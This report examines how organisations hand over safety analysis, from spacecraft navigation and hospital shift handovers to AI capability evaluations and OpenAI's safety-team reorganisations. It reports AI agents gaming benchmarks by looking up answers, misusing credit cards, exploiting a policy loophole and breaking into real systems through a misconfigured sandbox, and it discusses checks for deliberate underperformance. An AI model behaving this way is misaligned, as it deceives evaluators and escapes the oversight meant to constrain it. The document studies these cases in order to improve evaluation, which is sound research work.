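Halfway through the overlap, the teams should reverse roles. The receiving team chooses the inputs, runs the model and decides whether to trust the result, while the originating team watches and interrupts only to prevent a serious mistake. Before the switch, an expert may correct a newcomer's slip without either noticing. Once the newcomer leads, the expert can see what the newcomer hasn't learned. A development navigator watching a rehearsal for Climate Orbiter might have asked why nobody was using the spacecraft's own thruster data. After the orbiter was lost, NASA's investigation board recommended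 such a rehearsal for Mars Polar Lander, due to arrive that December, to check that its team was ready for a last-minute course correction.

Some situations will not come up during any overlap, so the receiving team also needs a right to call former analysts. For Polar Lander, the board wanted key members of the development team brought back and an attitude-control specialist to work alongside the navigators. Being able to call is not enough, however. In the *Columbia* case, the Houston engineer had doubts but still did not ask Huntington Beach. The agreement should therefore name the former analysts, pay for their time, and list the situations in which the receiving team has to call them, such as when an input falls outside the validated range or the team decides to overrule the model. This arrangement becomes less useful as the former analysts forget or become hard to find, so it cannot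 replace the earlier steps.

The last step is to set a condition that the receiving team must meet before it gets the authority to sign off results. This makes the handover depend on the team's readiness rather than on a date, although it transfers no knowledge. The shuttle programme's transition plan ended on a fixed date, regardless of what the Houston team could do by then. Climate Orbiter's flight planning had a similar gap. Its managers discussed an emergency course correction shortly before arrival, but had not prepared it or agreed when they would use it. The board advised Polar Lander's managers to set firm "go/no-go" criteria and to poll the specialists individually before committing. Before a handover, a manager could likewise ask each of the original analysts whether they would accept the new team's results.

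Authority can also be handed over in stages. The receiving team might first sign routine analyses within the validated range, while the originating team must still sign anything outside that range.

### Handovers between hospital shifts

The evidence on handovers is much better in hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to colleagues at every change of shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues report testing a programme called I-PASS in nine children's hospital units in the United States and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and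 gave feedback.

The researchers counted errors for six months before the programme and for the same six months of the year afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%. The change in unpreventable injuries was not statistically significant, which is reassuring because a better handover should not affect them. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

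The study had no control group, so something else that improved at the same time might have reduced the errors. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them. Medication errors, about half the total, hardly changed. The programme had seven parts, and Starmer and colleagues could not tell which mattered most.

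Later studies confirm that I-PASS improves handovers, but there is less evidence that it benefits patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but found no significant difference in outcomes such as readmission. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital with severe shortages, reports improvement in every element. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites further gains in varied settings but leaves open how well the method lasts among experienced doctors.

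These results apply only partly to safety analysis. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover as a transfer of patient information and accountability. The night doctor already knows how to treat pneumonia and needs to know which child has it. A team taking over a damage model may have all the facts and still lack the judgement to interpret them, which nobody can teach in two and a half minutes. The doctor can also examine the child and often knows by morning whether the treatment is working, while an analyst may wait years to learn that a result was wrong.

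I-PASS is a better guide to handing over unfinished work. An outgoing analyst could go through the open hazards in order of severity, explain what to do if a pending test goes badly, and ask the successor to repeat it back. At the Nimrod handover meetings, this would have made it much harder for BAE Systems to leave its customer unaware of how many hazards were still open.

### An acceptance test for the receiving team

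Before the new team takes over, it should analyse some cases for which somebody else knows the answer. NASA's standard recommends keeping benchmark cases that span a model's limits, but those are for checking that the program runs properly. Testing the analysts requires cases where running the program is not enough to get the right answer.

A test of the new team can start with past cases from which the original conclusions have been removed. The best cases are those in which somebody later measured what had happened, as with the tile damage from two earlier shuttle flights. If the only answer available is the old team's opinion, the examiner should discuss any disagreement rather than automatically mark it as a mistake, because the old team may be wrong. Huntington Beach's engineers, for example, would apparently have marked "the leading edge is safe" as correct.

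Seeded errors test whether the team can find an error that nobody has pointed out. The examiner plants one error in a sound analysis, such as pounds in place of newtons, 10 metres of pipe in place of 900, or an outdated failure rate. Some analyses should have no error, so that a team cannot pass by objecting to everything. The team should get credit only if it reports the error to someone with the power to stop the work. Climate Orbiter's navigators noticed a discrepancy and sent emails about it, but that would not have met this requirement.

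The test also needs cases outside the validated range that have no correct numerical answer. An analyst who responds well says which limit the case exceeds and by how much, refuses to treat the model's output as reliable, and calls someone with more experience. The examiner should make some of these cases hard to spot, with only one input outside the limits, as in *Columbia*'s case.

Someone outside both teams should hold the answers and set the marking scheme in advance. It would also help to give the test to members of the original team who did not write it. If these experienced analysts miss three flaws out of ten, the test may be unreasonable, or the original team may be less reliable than people thought.

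### How many cases are enough?

If a team misses a fraction m of flaws, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. A team that misses one flaw in five has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing a ten-case test.

To show with 95% confidence that the receiving team's miss rate is below 10%, the organisation needs a test that a team with a 10% miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time. The receiving team must therefore complete 29 cases without a miss, because a team with a 10% miss rate would do so 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for 28 cases. If the organisation allows one miss, it needs 46 cases. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss, and below 1% takes 299.

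| Team's true miss rate | Chance of passing 10 cases | Chance of passing 29 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 23% |
| 1% | 90% | 75% |

Even a team that misses only one flaw in twenty would fail the longer test more than three times out of four, and its managers would then want to let it try again. Repeated attempts weaken the test considerably. Given three attempts, each with ten fresh cases, the team that misses one flaw in five has a 29% chance of passing at least once. An organisation that allows another attempt should count the results of all attempts together.

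The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the real work. An examiner learns little more from ten versions of the same unit error than from one. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, because they are limited to flaws someone has thought of and because people are more alert during an acceptance test. The miss rate in ordinary work is therefore likely to be higher than the rate measured in the test.

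Testing a handover also takes considerable time and money. If each case takes three analysts two days, 29 cases take 174 analyst-days, plus preparation time. The organisation also pays two teams during the overlap, often after justifying the move as a way to save money. Many safety analyses do not have 29 past cases, let alone 29 with measured outcomes. One real analysis can supply several seeded ones, and reviewing a finished analysis takes less time than doing a new one, but heavy reuse makes the cases less independent.

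A test with few cases is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving competence. Ten cases would have an 89% chance of exposing the team that misses one flaw in five, and the flaws it missed would show what the two teams should work on next. If the team passes, the organisation could transfer authority for routine work only, keep a second signature from the originating team, and slip another 19 seeded cases into the following year's work. If the team caught all of those too, it would reach the total of 29, with 19 caught under normal working conditions. Somebody would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the results reached anyone who might act on them.

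## Which parts of an AI evaluation depend on undocumented judgement?

People running an AI evaluation have to decide what to test, how hard to push the model, which results to discard and how worried to be about the rest. Published methods help much less with these decisions than with the software. A new team can copy the tasks, the program that runs them and the program that marks the results, which makes an evaluation look easier to hand over than the shuttle's debris analysis.

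One evaluation with an unusually full public record assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, could automate research and development. A model that can do AI research could greatly speed up AI progress and the risks that come with it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk findings, examined Anthropic's reasoning closely. Experiments with other models, mostly on coding tests, show how much can go wrong in the earlier steps of an evaluation.

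| Step | What published methods usually specify | What they leave to the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | The capability of concern | Which measurable ability can stand in for it |
| Build tasks | Instructions, tools and the correct outcome | Whether success really shows the dangerous ability |
| Elicit capability | Prompts, tools and length limits | Whether more effort would raise the score |
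| Run the tests | Software and recommended hardware | Which failures are the equipment's fault |
| Read transcripts | How to sample and search them | What to look for |
| Find faulty tasks and grading errors | Checklists | Whether to repair, drop or keep a doubtful task |
| Decide whether the model has crossed a threshold | The wording of the threshold | Whether the evidence as a whole meets it |

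### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

Anthropic was concerned about automated research in any field, but focused on AI research, which its staff understood best, as an early proxy for the others. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* calls this choice probably correct but asks for an explicit argument, ideally one that compares early signs of automation in several fields. METR had not examined the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

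METR also questioned Anthropic's choice to assess whether the model could fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction, yet a test for full automation would give a reassuring result. The ammonia plant study found that decisions of this kind, about what to include in the analysis, had the greatest influence on the calculated risk.

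The next step is to build tasks for the model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Task validity requires that a model succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader record a success if and only if the model has succeeded. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist, but whoever applies it still has to imagine how a model might pass without the ability or fail despite having it.

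A model can pass a test without having the ability being tested if it has already seen the answer. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, its collection of tasks for measuring how well models work on their own, have public solutions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* tried to find out how many of these were among the 97 tasks in METR's benchmark of long tasks. It used METR's public code to confirm 35 of the 46 families of tasks involved, but could still only roughly estimate how many tasks had public solutions. METR's staff could presumably have filled in what an outsider couldn't learn from the code in minutes.

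### Getting the model to show what it can do

A model in an agent test works through a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, found that the choice of scaffold affects scores more than anything else in the set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

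Evaluators have to choose between a standard scaffold, which makes models easier to compare, and one tailored to a particular model, which better shows its full ability. For a dangerous capability, the tailored scaffold is usually more relevant, since a determined user would also look for the best tools. But Epoch AI warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

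Length limits matter too. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 of them for a proper attempt at GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Some companies that host the model allow fewer. Epoch AI also found that the setting for how hard the model should reason never correctly reached one host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An inexperienced evaluator might have mistaken this fault for evidence that extra reasoning did not help.

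Most of these faults lower the score, just as stray energy losses lowered the measurements in the sapphire experiments. The Glasgow physicists kept trying because they had the Russian figure to aim for. Similarly, when Epoch AI accesses a model through an unfamiliar host, it tries to reproduce a known score before trusting the connection. Someone testing a new model for a new danger has no known score to compare against, and must judge whether a low score is due to the model or to a fault in the test.

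Developers can fail to draw out their own models' full capabilities even though written advice exists, such as METR's guidelines for capability elicitation, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) cites. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a test of whether that model could choose the best moments for harmful actions. Anthropic wrote in its system card that the model was "under-elicited" on this test, badly enough to undermine the company's confidence in the result. Anthropic could not have learned this from the score alone, so somebody had to suspect that the model could do better.

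### Running the tests

Two evaluators can follow the same written specification and get different scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company could not match the official leaderboard scores when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computing tasks. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

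Anthropic then tested one Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit. Equipment errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the model's success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the model began to solve tasks with methods that needed more resources than the strict limit allowed, so the test no longer measured quite the same ability.

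This was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and Anthropic has now written it down. It recommends that benchmarks state both the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the point at which the system shuts a task down. Its engineers have noticed that success rates also vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they have not measured the effect. A developer can avoid this variation by reserving hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

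Some of the variation in scores is chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

| What changed | Test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11% | Epoch AI |
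| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% | Epoch AI |
| Connection to the model | tau-bench, model from MiniMax | 23 points, according to MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Prompt and randomness setting | GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss | Average scores from 74% to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Memory and processing power | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory, up to five times the baseline | SWE-bench, Claude | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
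| Nothing except the choice of run | SWE-bench Verified, three models | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show how large the error in a whole evaluation might be. They suggest that a gap of two or three points between models means little unless the evaluators repeated the test and used the same set-up for each model. The set-up could change whether a model near a danger threshold is judged to have crossed it, but even the larger effects may not matter for a model far below the threshold.

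### Reading transcripts and finding faults

A transcript is the complete record of a run, including the model's reasoning and every command it gave. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to help inspect the transcripts. Some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. Nobody had reported this behaviour before, and it could not be detected from the scores.

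Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used an AI agent to audit transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the runs it passed, or about 55% of all tasks. When Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audit was accurate, the model could apparently solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up without that help. The audit could detect the lookups, but Cursor had to run the second experiment to measure how much they had inflated the score. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

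OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, from a detailed audit, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If "broken" means that an honest solution cannot pass, a model solving tasks honestly could score only about 70%, but the model scored 87%. Either many of the broken tasks are too easy to pass, or the model passed them by copying the published fix. An evaluator who knew the benchmark well might have suspected that 87% was too high.

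A grader can also work as intended and still give a misleading result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem by finding a loophole in the booking policy, which broke the test's rules. The run is a failure if the evaluation is meant to test whether a model obeys instructions, but a success, and possibly a worrying one, if it is meant to test whether the model can find a way around restrictions.

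Evaluators can't read every transcript. For Opus 4.6, according to thezvi, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts to check whether Opus was deliberately underperforming or refusing in dangerous-capability tests. A sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Evaluators can look in the most likely places first, but only if they know where those are.

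Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss things even when the searchers know what they are looking for. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had an AI agent search for transcripts in which this could have happened, scanned about 141,000 of them and found three incidents.

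The original search depended on knowing which tests could reach the internet. The list of those tests was wrong, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic happened to notice them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

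### Sixteen people and a threshold

By the time Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, most of its tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy to rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR found several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the probability at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Staff could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects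 their own work, because its earlier experiments with programmers had suggested that they can't.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly said that the model did not meet the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one, and said it expected the company to correct this.

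METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking surprising answers is sensible, and the five may well have misread the question. But Anthropic checked only the answers that pointed to danger, so it had no comparable chance of finding someone who had given a reassuring answer because they misread the question. The Houston engineers had similarly looked for reasons to doubt Crater's alarming result and accepted the reassuring explanation.

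METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. This was reasonable, but it required expert judgement about how much evidence should have appeared by then. A progress report by METR (2026) openly lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources. There is no such public record for a model that the company has not yet released.

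### How far can outsiders check the judgement?

Anthropic's next report relied on judgement at least as much. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model might work against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting.

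Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks that second judgement into numbered claims, which makes it much easier to criticise than a bare verdict. Some are still hard for an outsider to test. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely" in the new models, based on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Another is that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", based on the company's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. A new team could copy both claims without knowing what would have changed "somewhat unlikely" to "likely".

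Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

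METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test the reasoning but had little means of checking whether the underlying transcripts and experiments were as Anthropic described them. The internal version did include examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

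In the earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR learned about the missing survey answer from correspondence with Anthropic. The original wording of the risk report would have misled any reviewer who had only the document. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms because, after engaging them, Anthropic had announced broader access for independent evaluators.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had far more access, including to a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR researcher Ajeya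 Cotra goes further, reading Anthropic's policy and METR's findings to mean that the company had crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

Two groups of experts saw the same written threshold and much of the same evidence, but disagreed on whether the models had reached it. Outsiders cannot easily judge which group was right, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR. METR discloses when redactions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

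### Is this work easier to copy than weapons design?

AI evaluators can repeat an experiment thousands of times, whereas nuclear weapons designers work in secret and can no longer test their designs, and the Houston team could not test a foam strike on a shuttle wing over a weekend. Kapoor and Stroebl's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. They published the transcripts and built a shared system for running tests, which they say eliminates common programming errors and cuts the time needed from weeks to hours. The British government also publishes code for many evaluations in a collection called Inspect Evals.

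Teams can build past lessons into evaluation software. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific results. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts that the agents could take, and the researchers changed the protocol to block them. They kept the final test data away from the agent, had a separate agent calculate the score, and used a third agent to look for cheating after checking its verdicts against human judgement. They also released the code and data, so a new team would inherit those precautions without having to rediscover the shortcuts.

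Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent testers, even though different groups use different prompts and settings. So for a simple multiple-choice test, outside teams can reproduce the results without help from the original team.

Replication is less reliable for agents, as Anthropic's trouble with Terminal-Bench shows. Its engineers did find the cause and publish it, but Western physicists failed to do the same for years with sapphire. The engineers could do so because they had seen that their scores did not match those on a public leaderboard. A company that privately tests for a dangerous capability may have no second score to compare with its own.

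The tests that are easiest to copy also tend to be the least informative about the newest models. A fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader is simple to share, but once models can do nearly all the tasks, a perfect replication only confirms that the test is too easy. Anthropic turned to its staff survey for this reason. Another organisation could send out the same questions, but its respondents would have different experience of the model.

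*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) argues that open software makes evaluation repeatable but does not settle where in the process human expertise belongs. Developers seem to accept that they need such expertise. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has urged evaluators to work with subject specialists, compare AI graders with human experts, and document their settings so that others can reproduce the results.

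A stronger test of the optimistic view would give two teams the same model, transcripts and written threshold, and have each decide independently whether the model had crossed it. METR's reviews come closest, but METR had read Anthropic's conclusions before reaching its own. Replications so far show that outsiders can often reproduce a score, but provide much less evidence about whether they would have stopped eliciting at the same point, excluded the same tasks or reached the same verdict.

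## What has happened as AI companies and agencies reorganised their evaluation teams?

OpenAI has changed the leadership of its work on catastrophic risks four times since July 2024. Journalists have followed these changes closely, partly because several people who left criticised the company in public. They usually report who resigned and who answers to whom, but seldom who runs the tests. The changes put the evaluators' unwritten judgement at risk, but it is hard to tell from this coverage whether OpenAI lost any of it.

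### OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a group of about 20 people who studied how to control AI systems far more capable than humans. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune (2024) names eight more safety researchers who left after them, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

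In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned. The company disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work to other departments. A later group, Mission Alignment, lasted until February 2026, when its members took other roles in the company, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

None of these was mainly an evaluation team. The dangerous-capability tests belonged to Preparedness, a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting on their own. Closing the other teams may have left the evaluators with fewer colleagues to consult, but it did not in itself reassign the tests to new people.

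| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Healthcare applications |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently nobody | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Implications of self-improving AI |
| Since July 2026 | Separate leaders for each subject, under Saachi Jain | |

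None of the three heads lasted a year. The first two changes became known without an announcement from OpenAI, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Scandinaro came from Anthropic, a competitor, where he had spent about nine months. He may have brought useful experience of Anthropic's methods, but he had to learn OpenAI's.

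All three stayed at the company when they gave up the job, so their successors could at least ask them questions. The head of a team also may not be the person who knows most about its tests. Under Candela, for example, Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* adds that other Preparedness researchers left soon after Mądry's reassignment. Their departures might have mattered more than his move, but the piece does not say how many left or what they had been doing.

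A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI, "details about safety procedures were very siloed". This person said they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes some staff lacking what Collins calls relational knowledge even before any handover.

### A committee with a rotating leader

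When Candela left Preparedness in 2025, OpenAI put all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that judges evaluation results and decides what safeguards a model needs. The group's leadership rotates every year. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

The first chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years. Replacing only the chair resembles changing an audit partner while keeping the audit firm, which seems to work better than changing both. This arrangement depends on the other members staying long enough to remember earlier decisions. OpenAI did not name those members in its 2025 framework, so outsiders could not check whether they had stayed.

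Changes among the members of a committee that advises OpenAI's board give some reason to doubt that it has kept its expertise. In May 2024 its members included Aleksander Mądry, John Schulman, the safety lead Lilian Weng and the chief executive, Sam Altman. By April 2025 Schulman and Weng had left the company, Mądry had moved to other work, and Altman was no longer on the committee.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

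Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026 after two years as OpenAI's head of safety systems, a job that had included the Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations, and its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

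A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI told several news outlets that it had not disbanded the team. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said it understood the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head.

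TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. In both accounts, senior researchers separately lead the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement, and Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness but is still at the company. OpenAI says the senior researchers all report to Jain. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

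Whether the same people ran the biological tests in June and August matters more for tacit expertise, but neither account settles this. According to TNW, nobody appeared to have lost a job, which would make the change much milder than the departure of most of Boeing's California engineers. OpenAI had also said in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread across several teams, so the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than it looked.

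### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

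Robinson gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He thought the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). He traced this to a culture too optimistic about solving problems as they arose. In an interview the following week, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he called for the kind of redundancy found in a commercial airport or a nuclear power station, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster.

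OpenAI replied that it held models back when it needed to slow down. Robinson did not complain, in the interview or the quoted parts of the essay, that OpenAI had lost expertise in its reorganisations. His resignation is evidence of how one senior employee viewed the company's culture and pace, but it is not evidence that a handover went badly.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson as the link between the people who built the models and the public, and notes that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He may therefore have known less than his colleagues about how to get a model to perform at its full ability. But after 12 reports, he probably left knowing which teams were slow to disclose a bad result, why a finding in an earlier report was worded cautiously, and what OpenAI had promised to include next time. His colleagues may know this too, and his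 successor could recover some of it from old drafts.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it, and much of the document dated from 2023. Candela, who worked closely on the 2025 version, had moved to other work, and Robinson left within weeks of that report. People who rewrite a threshold need to know why their predecessors set it where they did, and the existing document may not explain that.

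### Other companies and government institutes

Less is public about changes at other AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving. The article also mentions departures from xAI. Neither case shows that an evaluation passed to new people.

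Meta made a more direct change to a different kind of review, its assessments of the privacy and social risks of product changes. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues. In October it cut jobs in the organisation that did these reviews.

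Routine reviews are the easiest to automate, but new staff also learn from them what a normal case looks like. Reviewers who see only difficult cases may find it harder to notice when the system has wrongly classed a case as routine. Meta's experience may therefore become relevant to AI evaluation as companies ask models to read more of the transcripts, but it is not evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

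Obsolete noted in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that Fortune considered this a breach of the company's voluntary commitments. The missing report does not show that Google DeepMind had reorganised its evaluators.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name does not by itself change who does the tests, but both institutes have also lost senior people. The American institute's first director left in February 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had left by October 2026, when *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News International, described him as its former chief scientist. These departures are too few to show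 how much testing experience either institute still has.

### What outside evaluators can add

AI companies also get help from third-party evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in looking for deceptive behaviour. The two government institutes test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, usually by agreement with the developer. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

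Outside evaluators can sometimes remember more about a company's past risk assessments than its current staff do. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, so its staff could compare each argument with the previous one. If a company has replaced its own evaluators between reviews, METR's reviewers may be the only people who remember why they objected last time. They may also have seen the same mistake at another company.

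What external reviewers can find depends on their access. METR had far more access for its November review of Anthropic than for its October one, and reached a less reassuring conclusion, though the two reviews also covered different subjects.

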